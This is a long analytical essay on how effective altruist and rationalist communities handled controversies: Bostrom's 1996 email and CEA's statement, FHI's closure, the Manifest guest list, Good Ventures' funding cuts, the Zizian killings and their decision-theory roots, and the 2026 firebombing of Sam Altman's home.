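
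Bostrom was less definite about the ideas. He called it deeply unfair that unequal access to education, nutrients and health care sometimes leads to differences in cognitive capacity. He raised the question of whether genes also contribute to differences between groups, but said it was not his area of expertise and that he would leave it to people with more relevant knowledge. He rejected eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but favoured wide choice for parents who use genetic screening, including for some enhancements. He did not say directly whether he still believed the claim about average IQ, as distinct from how he had worded it.

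That silence matters because psychologists agree that Black and white Americans have had different average scores on IQ tests, but mainstream scientists see no evidence that genes explain the difference. On the forum, a member called titotal listed some of the reasons to look to the environment instead. In one study, adoption from a poor family into a rich one raised a child's score by 12 to 18 points, more than the whole remaining gap of about 9.5 points. Average scores for entire populations have risen by 18 points in 50 years, and the gap between the races narrowed by 5 points in 30 years, which is too fast for genetic change to be the cause.

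Habiba Banu, an effective altruist, wrote the most widely supported criticism of the apology, *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* (2023). She thought it cowardly of Bostrom to dwell on the age of the email, the low standards of the mailing list and his fear of a smear campaign. She also objected that he had left out the history of eugenics. American eugenics programmes sterilised about 60,000 people, and defendants at Nuremberg cited a book by the American eugenicist Madison Grant. A commenter in the forum thread *Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* could not tell whether Bostrom thought the email was wrong or only bad publicity. That doubt is reasonable, since Bostrom had recommended tact in the email mainly because bluntness would harm him.

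Other readers respected Bostrom more for what he had refused to say. A forum member who described himself as a Black Nigerian living in the UK was relieved that Bostrom had not professed a more acceptable view than the one he held. On EA Forum's *Bostrom apology* page, which collects the main posts, the vote totals were 231 for Banu's post and 156 for one by that member. The paragraph on genetics only harmed Bostrom, which suggests that he was reporting his real position. But non-experts normally defer to the scientific consensus, and by leaving the matter for others "to debate" he implied that the experts had not reached one.

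Torres went further, arguing in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* that longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority, is partly fueled by scientific racism. The email is weak evidence for this. Bostrom did not mention eugenics or future generations in it, and the arguments for longtermism that he later published do not depend on any claim about race. His apology gave Torres some support, because he discussed eugenics in it unprompted.

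### Four sentences from CEA

On 12 January, three days after the date on the apology, Shakeel Hashim, who handled CEA's communications, posted *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email* (Hashim, 2023), a single paragraph signed by the centre. It begins with the claim that effective altruism rests on "the core belief that all people count equally". CEA then condemns Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words", rejects the racist language and the "callous discussion of ideas that can and have harmed Black people", and calls all this inconsistent with its mission of building a welcoming community.

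The opening sentence of CEA's statement is about moral worth, but Bostrom's email was about test scores, and in it he said he did not want Black people treated badly. Someone can believe that two groups differ in average IQ and also that their members' lives matter equally. By contrasting its core belief with his words, CEA implied that Bostrom rejected that belief.

The condemnation is also vague about its target. CEA did not say whether "words" meant the email, the apology or both. It rejected callous discussion of harmful ideas but did not say whether the ideas were false, so a reader could not tell whether a politer discussion would have been acceptable. It left out that the email was 26 years old and that Bostrom had repudiated it, and it linked to neither document. It also did not mention any consequence, such as whether Bostrom could still speak at CEA's conferences.

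Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed Bostrom's institute, was clearer in its own one-paragraph statement the next day. It referred to both the old email and the recent apology and said that it rejected "both the views themselves and the abhorrent language". It also said that it did not moderate its members' opinions, which made the limits of its condemnation clear.

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong. The morning after the statement appeared, he wrote that few things from CEA had made him feel so badly represented, and readers gave his comment a score of 177. "Organizations themselves don't have beliefs", he argued, so a person who wants to take a position should sign it. In his view, organisations that pretend to have beliefs usually do so to avoid responsibility. He was confident that many of CEA's own employees felt misrepresented too.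 He suspected that the statement was deliberately vague, because criticising the apology would anger the many effective altruists who found it reasonable, and the public would be angry if CEA didn't criticise it.

Habryka also denied that all people count equally in effective altruism. Health economists compare treatments by the years of healthy life they add, so they often put young patients ahead of old ones. Effective altruists have long discussed whether artificial minds or unusually sensitive beings might matter more than an ordinary human. Habryka said he weighed people about equally because human minds seem to differ little in the ways that matter, an empirical claim that evidence could in principle overturn. He thought a promise of equality that rests on such evidence could not reassure anyone in the way CEA intended.

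Amber Dawn replied to him within hours, and her comment scored slightly higher than his, at 187. She took "count equally" to mean that one person's wellbeing is no more important than another's. If a treatment would give a young woman 50 more healthy years and an old man ten, a doctor who treats the woman first still counts each year the same. CEA's statement linked to a similar explanation, which asks people to give everyone's interests equal weight wherever or whenever they live. Devin Kalish added that utilitarian philosophers from Jeremy Bentham to Peter Singer had held this view, and he doubted that readers would have quibbled over the sentence if it had not accompanied criticism of somebody they admired.

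Dawn and Kalish understood the sentence as most people would. Habryka was right that it leaves a foundational problem, because giving equal weight to equal amounts of wellbeing gives more weight to a being that can feel twice as much. But that problem is irrelevant to the email, because an IQ score does not measure how much a person can suffer or enjoy. Even if Bostrom's claim had been true, it would not have shown that anyone's welfare counts for more.

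On 20 January Hashim apologised for much of the statement. He had drafted it as a quotation for journalists and now thought that posting it to the community had been a mistake. He said he had meant to condemn the original email and had not considered that anyone might be unsure of this. He had included the first sentence in case people concluded from the email that effective altruism was racist, not to suggest that Bostrom disagreed with it. CEA had since edited its introductory essay to explain "count equally" in Dawn's sense, and to say that principles like this were mostly "core hypotheses, but subject to revision".

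That last change undercut the statement, because CEA had condemned Bostrom's words by appeal to a core belief and eight days later described such beliefs as open to revision. Still, CEA did not invent the principle to deal with Bostrom, since its website already explained impartiality. Hashim's account largely settles why CEA condemned the email. It wanted to protect its reputation, though he said he also wanted members to hear that CEA cared about inclusion. A commenter replied that CEA's media policy forbade employees to speak on controversial issues without their leaders' permission. If so, Habryka had a point about the staff, because outsiders could not know how many of them agreed with the statement.

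### The case for saying something

Several members would have preferred that CEA say nothing. One called the matter personal and unrelated to CEA's work. Others thought it disloyal to disown an intellectual founder so abruptly, and the psychologist Geoffrey Miller compared the statement to the panicked reactions of university administrators.

The best answer to critics of the condemnation came from britomart, a commenter who gave to a charity recommended by effective altruists but did not belong to the movement. Britomart had found Bostrom's explanation off-putting and was relieved to see an institution say that racism was unwelcome. Given Bostrom's standing, britomart would have taken silence as tacit approval, or as a sign that avoiding controversy mattered more than making people of colour feel welcome. Another member objected that a movement which had spent hundreds of millions of dollars,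 mostly in Africa, could hardly have a racism problem. Britomart replied that a person can believe Black people are less intelligent and still send them aid.

A commenter called Jason wrote that leaders must accept more scrutiny, and that trust would be toxic if it protected a founder's comfort at everyone else's expense. He added that newcomers could not be expected to read the whole argument, so they needed something short that members could link to. Chana Messinger, also on the forum, doubted that the statement was even harsh, since Bostrom had called his own email disgusting.

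These members had a good case for a statement, but not for this one. A better statement would have named the 1996 email, noted the apology, and said that the email's claim about race was wrong as well as offensive. It would have told Black readers more, but it would also have been harder to write, because some effective altruists thought the claim might be true.

A commenter soon listed a dozen reasons under the statement to reject hereditary racial differences in intelligence. Someone answered with a much longer defence of the idea, which scored 41 points to the list's 37. These scores are poor evidence of what members believed, because the forum's moderators warned that week that many new accounts had appeared to vote and comment, and that people who feel strongly about the subject sometimes organise to sway votes. The moderators gathered the discussion into one thread and kept new posts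 on the subject off the front page for most readers. But people who came to the statement for reassurance that Black people counted equally still found an argument about Black people's intelligence below it.

### Judging the claim or judging the act of saying it

Rationalists use the word "decoupling" for considering a claim apart from who makes it, why, and what might follow. A strong decoupler who reads the sentence in Bostrom's 1996 email wants to know whether it is true, while someone who decouples less treats it as an act and asks what a person is doing when he announces that he likes it. Bostrom was defending decoupling in the email, and he wanted credit for stating offensive things objectively. One commenter under CEA's statement thought the two kinds of people could no longer share a forum and that the movement should split.

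Decoupling is useful in a community that asks people to consider shrimp, unborn generations and digital minds. If members learn that they will lose standing for reaching some conclusions, they will stop saying honestly what they think, and others won't be able to correct them. Some effective altruists also feared that policing tone would drive out autistic members, who can find it hard to tell what will offend. An autistic member replied that open discussion of race and IQ made him feel sick and anxious, and that Bostrom had known he was breaking a taboo. The email supports his second point, since Bostrom predicted in it that people would call him a racist.

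Banu argued that ignoring context also makes people worse at finding the truth. Racists have used claims about inherited intelligence to justify atrocities for more than a century, often in the language of science, which is a reason to be suspicious of the next such claim and check it more carefully. A movement that judges actions by their results also has to count the effects of making these claims. Deborah Ogunnoiki, a Black student of classics and philosophy at Oxford, told Cherwell it terrified her that someone who could have taught her would "casually suggest that my race makes me less intelligent".

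The two sides were often answering different questions. People can ask whether a hypothesis is true without announcing it with relish, and can condemn such an announcement without lying about the evidence. Effective altruists could have agreed on this in January 2023, but CEA's phrase "callous discussion of ideas" was vague enough for each side to read its own fears into it.

### Oxford's inquiry and the end of the institute

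In early 2023 an anonymous member called on Bostrom to step down as director of FHI while remaining a professor. The author mostly criticised his management, saying that he had gone through five to ten administrators in a decade and let relations with the faculty break down. The author gave the apology as the latest example, since Bostrom had apparently published it without asking a colleague or a communications professional to check it. A former employee agreed under his own name. Others who knew the institute credited Bostrom with making it a unique place to think, and one member argued that closing FHI in an orderly way would be better than handing it to somebody who might squander its integrity.

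Oxford had meanwhile suspended Bostrom and forbidden him to contact his colleagues. The journalist Tom Ough tells the story in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Staff wanted the university to clarify their situation, but it would discuss FHI only with its suspended director. The inquiry concluded in August 2023, when the university told Bostrom that it did not regard him as a racist or believe that he held racist views, and that it accepted his apology as sincere. He returned to work and added an abridged version of the finding to his apology page.

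The university had condemned Bostrom's views "in the strongest terms possible" in January, while it was still investigating. Its later finding that he held no racist views is hard to reconcile with that condemnation, and with the faculty's rejection of the views it had found in his apology. But the people who ran the inquiry had no stake in effective altruism's reputation, so their finding is better evidence about Bostrom than CEA's paragraph or his friends' testimonials.

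The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed on 16 April 2024, after trouble with its university that began well before Bostrom apologised for the email. According to its closing statement, the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising from 2020, more than two years before the apology, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Bostrom's staff resented the university's paperwork and habitually avoided it, which the university resented. The institute had also outgrown the faculty that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers.

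Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI. When he asked whether the email played any part, the university said no. Oxford did not contradict Bostrom when Ough sent it questions, but gave only a vague statement about reviewing its research structures. The email may still have hurt FHI, because it sidelined the director for seven months while his colleagues were trying to save the institute. Nobody has produced evidence that it did more.

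### Manifest and the guest list

The quarrel resumed in June 2024 over invitations to Manifest, a festival in Berkeley about prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. It was held at Lighthaven, a venue that Lightcone owns. The Guardian reported that the guests included people known for promoting eugenics or racist ideas. An attendee who otherwise enjoyed the weekend largely agreed, writing under a pseudonym in *My experience at the recently controversial conference/festival on prediction markets* (2024). The attendee counted eight such people among the special guests of Manifest and a related event, and described people sounding out newcomers with euphemisms such as an interest in "demographics". The attendee concluded that effective altruists should "add some distance" between themselves and the rationalists.

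The organiser who had invited about 40 of the roughly 60 special guests replied on the EA Forum that people should blame him for the list. He did not endorse all his guests' opinions and found some distasteful, but he stood behind every invitation because each guest had something to teach. The political writer Richard Hanania, the most controversial guest, had publicly defended prediction markets. The organiser also partly distanced the festival from effective altruism. He and his two colleagues were "proudly EA", he wrote, but they had not marketed the event that way, no EA funder had sponsored it, and he guessed that only 15 to 25 per cent of attendees would call themselves EAs.

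A Black attendee wrote that she had nearly stayed away because of Hanania. She walked past someone asking him why Black people do badly in so many fields, which "did not feel great". Many of the provocative guests were kind to her and she left feeling fine, but she thought many others would not have. A professional forecaster who runs an AI think tank said he did not attend because of such guests. Inviting everyone therefore still excludes people who would rather stay at home than hear a debate about their own abilities.

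In a comment on the pseudonymous attendee's post, Ben Millwood tried to replace "controversial" with a better criterion, "exclusionary". He wrote that nobody minds a speaker with unusual views on quantum mechanics or nuclear power, and that the trouble comes from beliefs that hurt people and shut them out of the discussion. A commenter named River replied that any belief will put somebody off, so this criterion would let each offended person veto a speaker. Millwood answered that he meant beliefs about people who might be taking part. That narrows the category a good deal but leaves open how offensive such a belief must be before an organiser should act. Members went on to invent test cases, such as a speaker who believes that nobody called Bob has moral worth, but never agreed on an answer.

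### Putting distance with money

A donor can distance itself from a cause by ending its grants, without persuading anyone else. In mid-2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, announced that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes" making up less than 5 per cent of its yearly grants. Its official reason was that working in so many fields had stretched its leaders too thin. It added that the decision did not reflect on the value of the grantees' work, and that the staff of Open Philanthropy, which recommended its grants, had not made the decision.

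Moskovitz gave fuller reasons in an exchange with Habryka on the EA Forum. Habryka suggested that reputation was a large part of it. Moskovitz called this basically right, but said that the harm also fell on the movement, and later that "reputational risks" was too narrow a phrase. For example, research on the moral status of digital minds might lead the public to think that people worried about AI were afraid of conscious robots. He also complained that the rationalists had turned tolerance into a "purity test", welcoming people with the most fringe opinions so long as one of their contrarian views was true. When a commenter said it would be unfair to blame the rationalists for Hanania's presence at Manifest, Moskovitz replied that their decoupling norms made room for such people, even in other groups' spaces.

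He wrote, "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore", even if supporting it seemed to do more good than harm in expectation. Few donors in a movement built on expected value would say so openly. He was accepting a loss by his own standards, unlike an organisation that posts a condemnation and carries on as before. But the grantees bore most of that loss, and the official announcement mentioned limited time but not the rationalists.

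Habryka had a stake in the argument, since Good Ventures would no longer fund Lightcone. He called the policy a blacklist because it excluded groups for their associations even if they worked on AI safety, which was still one of the foundation's priorities. In a 2025 podcast, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he claimed that Open Philanthropy could by then recommend only projects that were obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, since its staff had too little contact with him to argue for exceptions. The hosts acknowledged that the episode was one-sided. Another forum member had already questioned whether the cuts would work as public relations, because most of the bad press concerned FTX and AI risk, and Good Ventures would keep funding work on AI risk.

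The withdrawal partly ended in October 2025, when a member of Open Philanthropy's staff announced that Good Ventures would again consider grants for research on digital minds and, case by case, for some work on right-of-centre AI policy and the long-run future.

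## Warnings, bans and the Zizians

Moskovitz could distance himself from the rationalists by ending his grants, while people who run workshops, shared houses and forums distance themselves from someone by excluding them. Rationalists had cut off Ziz LaSota years before the January 2025 shootout in Vermont made her notorious, so they did not invent their objections to her afterwards. But exclusion did not stop LaSota from finding followers, and some of those followers' beliefs about conflict came from ideas that rationalists had developed and still held.

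### Who can keep somebody out

Exclusion in these circles usually starts when someone has a bad experience with a person at a workshop or in a shared house and tells friends. Eventually an organiser hears about it, but each organiser can decide only for the events or spaces they run. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Bay Area organisation that teaches techniques for clear thinking, can refuse an applicant. Housemates can ask a guest to leave. LessWrong's moderators can delete comments and ban an account temporarily or permanently, and its readers can vote a comment down.

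The community has no tribunal to hear both the accusation and the reply, and a newcomer who arrives a year later may never learn of the accusation. Someone who has lost an account can still start a blog, rent a house and invite the blog's readers. Organisers who have heard only rumours must also judge whether a person is dangerous or merely odd, which is difficult because many harmless people in the community hold odd beliefs.

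### From the workshop to the protest

LaSota, who blogged as Ziz, spent a lot of time among Bay Area rationalists in the 2010s. One of them later recalled meeting her at a workshop run by CFAR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. She took part in a scheme to house rationalists cheaply on boats. On her blog she combined militant veganism with a theory that the two halves of the brain hold separate personalities, and she advised readers, "Never do the right thing because it's the right thing." One LessWrong user who knew the blog took her to mean that society's idea of goodness is corrupt and people must free themselves from it.

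LaSota turned against CFAR and MIRI. In November 2019 she and three others, wearing robes and masks, blocked the way into a site north of San Francisco where CFAR was holding a reunion, and police arrested all four. A website called zizians.info later collected accusations against her circle. One rationalist recommended the website but said it might be biased. LaSota rejects the name "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends formed a cult.

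Rationalists agreed that people should stay away from Ziz but disagreed about how to warn them. One wrote that her blog was "openly, obviously evil" and noted that she endorsed the Sith religion from *Star Wars*. Another thought this warning would backfire, because a reader who expected a cartoon villain would find some sensible passages and might then take the rest too seriously. He preferred to tell people that several of those who got involved with her had killed themselves or ended up worse off, and to advise them against trying to follow the details of her worldview. A third had read parts of the blog, thought nearly all of it was nonsense, and wanted to know why some intelligent people couldn't see that.

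The advice to leave the details alone was probably the safest for a stranger, but it was awkward on a forum that encourages people to examine arguments for themselves.

### Six deaths and the warning between them

In November 2022, members of the group allegedly attacked Curtis Lind, their landlord in Vallejo, California. Lind survived and fatally shot one of them, Emma Borhanian. On New Year's Eve, somebody shot Rita and Richard Zajko in their home in Pennsylvania. Their daughter Michelle was close to LaSota. Days after the funeral, state police found Michelle in a hotel with LaSota and another friend, Daniel Blank. Police briefly detained Michelle and Blank, and charged LaSota with hindering the investigation because she would not answer questions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that a court released LaSota on bail and she stopped appearing in court.

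In early 2023, a "community alert" about LaSota appeared on LessWrong, linking to an article published elsewhere. A reader who later assessed the article for the forum's yearly review praised it for separating observations from inferences and for including details in LaSota's defence.

The comments showed how hard it is for acquaintances to judge such a warning. One acquaintance had known Blank as sensitive and caring, and found his possible involvement the most surprising part. Another commenter replied that people often overcompensate for a trait they despise in themselves, so gentleness might hide its opposite. A third objected that this reasoning treats evidence of innocence as evidence of guilt and would be wrong in all but a few cases. The objection was sound, and no prosecutor has charged Blank with a killing.

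Another commenter wrote that he ate meat, cared little about animal suffering and was ready for the death threats. Readers downvoted him heavily. Someone defended him, arguing that a community has to push back against people like LaSota, and was told that the need to do something does not make any particular action worth doing.

The reviewer praised the alert but did not recommend it for the 2023 collection, writing that there was little reason for anyone to read it in 2025 or later unless LaSota got back in the news. Someone then replied that the post was, unfortunately, relevant again.

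On 17 January 2025 somebody killed Lind, the main witness against the people accused of attacking him. Three days later US Border Patrol agents in Vermont stopped a car carrying Teresa Youngblut and Felix Bauckholt. Associated Press' *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026) reports that officers had been watching the pair since a hotel worker reported seeing them in black tactical gear, and Youngblut with a gun. Prosecutors say Youngblut opened fire. Agent David Maland died, and another agent wounded Youngblut and killed Bauckholt. In February police in Maryland arrested LaSota, Zajko and Blank after a landowner found them living in box trucks on his property.

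The six deaths include two members of the group, Borhanian and Bauckholt, who were shot by people outside it. It is hard to see what a better forum warning would have prevented, since LaSota was by then a fugitive from courts in two states, which, unlike forum moderators, could order an arrest.

### The charges

No court had convicted anyone of any of these killings by early December 2026.

| Defendant | Charges | Position |
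|---|---|---|
| Ziz LaSota | Federal charge of possessing guns as a fugitive; Pennsylvania charge of hindering police | Pleaded not guilty to the federal charge; in custody awaiting trial; not charged with any killing |
| Michelle Zajko | Murder of her parents, burglary and conspiracy; supplying the Vermont guns by lying to a dealer; Maryland gun, drug and trespassing charges | Denies killing her parents; no murder trial yet |
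| Daniel Blank | Maryland gun, drug and trespassing charges | On bail from February 2026; case since suspended |
| Teresa Youngblut | Federal charges of murdering Maland and assaulting two other agents | Pleaded not guilty; prosecutors seek the death penalty |
| Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham | Attempted murder of Lind; murder of Borhanian, because she died in the attack | Both pleaded not guilty |
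| Maximilian Snyder | Murder of Lind | Pleaded not guilty |

Pennsylvania prosecutors charged Zajko only in June 2026 and said that she had not acted alone, according to ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026). She has suggested in court filings that her father may have killed her mother and then himself. The information about the pleas in California comes from *Zizians Cult Linked to Six Deaths Explored in Andy Ngo's Book*, a late 2026 article on the news aggregator Head Topics.

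Youngblut's lawyer disputes the police version of the shootout, writing in a filing that there are reasons to doubt the "accuracy and forthrightness" of the officers' accounts (Keays, 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). In September the judge complained that prosecutors and defence were exchanging evidence too slowly, and set another hearing for 23 November (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*).

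Fenton (2026) reported on 12 November, in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, that LaSota will defend herself at her federal trial. Much of the other recent detail about her comes from Andy Ngo, a conservative activist who is openly hostile to the group and whose reports are more reliable on court orders than on anything else. Ngo writes in *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself* that Maryland suspended its own case against her in August. He also reports, in *Judge denies trans death cult leader’s release*, that the federal judge refused to release her on 24 November, considering her dangerous and likely to flee.

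### What rationalists said after Vermont

Rationalists who spoke for their community after the shootout said that they had shunned the group for years, that the group saw them as enemies, and that rationalism was not the source of its violence.

They had shunned LaSota, but they gave up little by doing so because she was a hostile blogger without money. Effective altruists who had doubts about Bankman-Fried from 2018 onwards were dealing with a rising donor, and the movement kept its ties to him. Shunning LaSota also could only influence people who were around to hear about it. Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota before his arrest beyond reading her blog, according to Ozy Brennan's August 2025 article in *Asterisk* magazine, *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*

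The group's hostility is equally well documented, since LaSota went to jail for a protest against CFAR. But she opposed the rationalist organisations partly because she held to their ideas more strictly than they did. A LessWrong commenter explaining her outlook remarked that other rationalist organisations might claim to follow the community's unusual decision theories, yet in practice seemed to decide as everyone else does.

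The claim that the violence came from elsewhere is the most open to dispute. One proposed source is animal rights. A commenter argued that anyone who equates factory farming with the Holocaust will see almost everyone as a Nazi or a collaborator, and that LaSota added a commitment to escalate every conflict to the end. Another commenter replied that violence like hers does nothing for animals, and that none of the known victims worked on a factory farm. The reply is persuasive, because the dead include a landlord in conflict with his tenants, a member's estranged parents and an agent at a traffic stop. If the charges are true, this looks more like a way of handling personal conflict and police than a campaign for animals, and LaSota's way of handling conflict drew on decision theory.

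### Never giving in to a threat

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when you know what you want. In causal decision theory, the most familiar version, you choose the act with the best effects. Yudkowsky developed an alternative, timeless decision theory, around 2010, and other rationalists produced a close relative called updateless decision theory. They wanted a theory that works even when agents can predict one another, as AI programs could if they read each other's code. Under these theories, you choose roughly as if you were deciding what your reasoning produces everywhere it matters, including in the mind of anyone trying to predict you.

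Blackmail shows the difference. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens to do $5,000 of damage, which would cost him $200 to carry out. Once he has made the threat, paying is cheaper than suffering the damage, so a person who considers only the effects from that point on will pay. A blackmailer who can predict this will make the threat. If he can see that his target would never pay, he has nothing to gain and could waste $200, so he leaves that person alone, and the target keeps the $1,000 that someone willing to pay would lose.

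LaSota concluded from this that one should never yield to a threat, however much harm resisting does at the time. By her account, she applied this in a quarrel with a housemate she called abusive. After reporting him to the authorities, she felt bound not to let him benefit from aggression meant to drive her out. She considered leaving, but also considered putting something in his car's tank at night to destroy the engine. A commenter who cited this passage summarized her principle as retaliating even when it makes things worse, as long as people can predict the retaliation well enough never to provoke it.

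Other rationalists call this a misreading, and the blackmail example shows why. Refusal is worthwhile only if the other side predicts it and is deterred. Suppose a reputation for refusing deters nine blackmailers in ten. Over ten encounters, someone who always pays loses $10,000 and someone who always refuses loses $5,000, so refusing is better. Now suppose the fight ends in death or life imprisonment, a loss valued at $5 million. The refuser loses $5 million to save $10,000. To break even, refusal would have to deter all but one threat in 5,000.

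The blackmail argument also applies poorly to police officers and landlords. An agent who pulls over a car does not estimate whether the driver would rather die than submit, and officers who expect a gunfight bring more officers. Their conduct barely depends on the driver's policy, so under timeless decision theory, as under ordinary caution, the driver should stop and hire a lawyer. A person can also refuse to pay a blackmailer without attacking him. One LessWrong commenter argued that what ordinary people do without much thought is already closer to updateless than to causal decision theory, and that people who think the fancy theories require them to behave radically differently have usually misunderstood those theories badly.

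That is a good defence of the theory, but it does not settle the charge against the community. Eleven days after the shootout, the journalist Max Read asked in *The Zizians and the Rationalist death cults* (2025) why rationalism had been "a breeding ground" for so many groups that resemble cults. Critics need not show that LaSota understood decision theory correctly. They can argue that rationalists presented a difficult mathematical subject as a guide to living and praised people for acting on conclusions that others found bizarre, and that sooner or later someone would misapply it violently. But a great many people have read about timeless decision theory on LessWrong, and prosecutors have charged only a handful of LaSota's associates, so the theory cannot be enough by itself to make anyone violent. Whether it contributed is a question about these particular people, which is where Brennan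 started.

### Brennan's interviews

Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, interviewed ten people linked to several troubled groups on the edges of the rationalist community, as well as others who remembered the community's early years. The groups included the Zizians; Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival whose leader dominated its members; and Leverage Research, an organisation where some researchers came to believe they had to defend themselves against demons. Brennan counted perhaps half a dozen such groups.

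Many academics who study cults treat beliefs as secondary and attribute a cult's control over its members to isolation, lost sleep and the leader's manipulation. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that beliefs were the core of the problem in their own cases. Brennan concluded the same about the Zizians, and blamed the violence on an obscure version of decision theory in which you should always escalate when threatened. Members had argued for this theory seriously and coherently long before the group had weapons. Snyder could hardly have been under the personal control of someone he knew mainly as a blogger, which seemed to Brennan to confirm that beliefs were the core of the problem.

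The article traces the trouble further back, to what newcomers hope for. Readers of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning, come away with an implicit promise that a better way of thinking will make them brilliant and happy and let them help save humanity. Brennan says this is not true. Most people get over the disappointment. Those who are ill, poor or estranged from their families, as many transgender members are, have more reason to keep looking for someone who will fulfill the promise, and find it harder to leave when they meet the wrong person.

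Rationalists also admire taking ideas seriously, which means acting on everything a belief implies, and "agency", which means pursuing your goals even when that breaks the rules. Brennan defends both habits, partly because they led rationalists to worry early about AI and Covid, but thinks they are dangerous together. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew members of the Zizians and of Leverage, told Brennan that rationalists who distrust ordinary experts often defer to a different authority instead of thinking for themselves.

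Fear of AI makes this worse for people who believe extinction is near but cannot get a job preventing it. Some instead work endlessly on their own minds, hoping to become useful. One interviewee who knew the Zizians said that such high stakes can make a gunfight with the police seem no more remarkable than a quarrel about the dishes.

The damaging groups in the study differed most clearly from those that did well in how members spent their days. Members of the damaging groups described tense conversations that lasted ten hours, including one about what it meant to eat the last chip. The groups that did well had tasks at which they could visibly fail. In Benton House, an early rationalist home that turned out well, people learned to drive, got programming jobs and played games. One resident had arrived depressed and unemployed and believed in saving the world as fervently as members of the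 damaging groups did, so neither his belief nor his vulnerability was enough to ruin him.

Brennan is open about the study's weaknesses. The interviewees included former partners, former clients and the father of a friend of Brennan's child. These ties gave Brennan candid answers that an outside reporter might not have got, but made detachment difficult. Brennan calls anything written about the Zizians' inner life speculative, because there are no former members to interview, but contradicts this by describing the evidence for the decision-theory explanation as "unequivocal". Brennan also assumes that the accused did what prosecutors allege. Ten interviews about groups that went wrong, with a few comparisons to ones that didn't, cannot show whether rationalists produce more such groups than other people do. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone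 else, only more interesting to read about.

Even with those limits, the article differs from a disavowal, because Brennan looked for what the community had contributed instead of stopping at the claim that the Zizians were outcasts who had misread a theory. Accountability would also require the community to change its practices, which Brennan could only recommend. Brennan wrote that rationalists should give newcomers realistic expectations, especially about their chances of working in AI safety, and stop treating people who can't as failures. Brennan also wanted them to talk more about "ethical injunctions", things you should not do even when you have a very good argument for doing them, such as murder. Yudkowsky had written about ethical injunctions in 2008, so the community already had the idea when LaSota arrived.

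Brennan's other advice is hard to combine with shunning. When a friend joins a group that is going wrong, Brennan says, people should stay in touch and avoid attacking the friend or making them defend the group. Members of Leverage who had to justify their employer at every party went to fewer parties, and so lost contact with people who might have told them that their colleagues' beliefs were strange. Organisers still have to keep a dangerous person out of a workshop, but the advice is about that person's followers, whom people also tend to shun after a public warning.

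## Denying membership after the 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026 PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, had to explain its connection to a man arrested after a firebomb hit the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The man had posted on PauseAI's public chat server, but its organisers said they barely knew him, whereas rationalists had known LaSota for years before they shunned her. Nobody has shown PauseAI's account to be wrong, but its critics cared less about his membership than about an idea he shared with the campaigners, that AI may wipe out humanity.

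### The attack and the criminal case

In a *Criminal Complaint* (2026), FBI agent Alexis Villalobos alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses owned by Altman at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. he reached OpenAI's headquarters and hit the glass doors with a chair. Security staff reported that he said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a lighter. Nobody was hurt.

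He was also carrying a three-part document. In the first part, "Your Last Warning", he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that he had to lead by example if he was going to urge others to kill. He listed the names and addresses of people who appeared to be AI executives, board members and investors. The second part was about "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived. Villalobos adds that Moreno-Gama seems to have emailed a similar document to people at his former college that day.

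Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property by fire or explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a category that includes incendiary devices. California prosecutors brought eight charges. Two are for the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard at the house, according to WOKV's *Attorney for suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home* (2026). The state charges carry penalties from 19 years to life. He pleaded not guilty to them on 5 May, AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reported. Officials had not said whether Altman was at home.

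His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case a "property crime, at best" and blamed a mental health crisis. At a hearing on 8 July, she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court* (2026). His diagnosis would let him request diversion, in which a court orders treatment and suspends the prosecution, but Ward said the defence was not pursuing that for now. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence justifies a trial. No news outlet seems to have reported its outcome, or any verdict, by early December 2026.

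Police also considered whether he had help. In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. A housekeeper later found a gun in a room registered to him.

### What PauseAI said

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, is the largest single funder of PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in May 2023. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" the day it happened, in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). He did not have to discuss membership because nobody had yet linked the suspect to any group.

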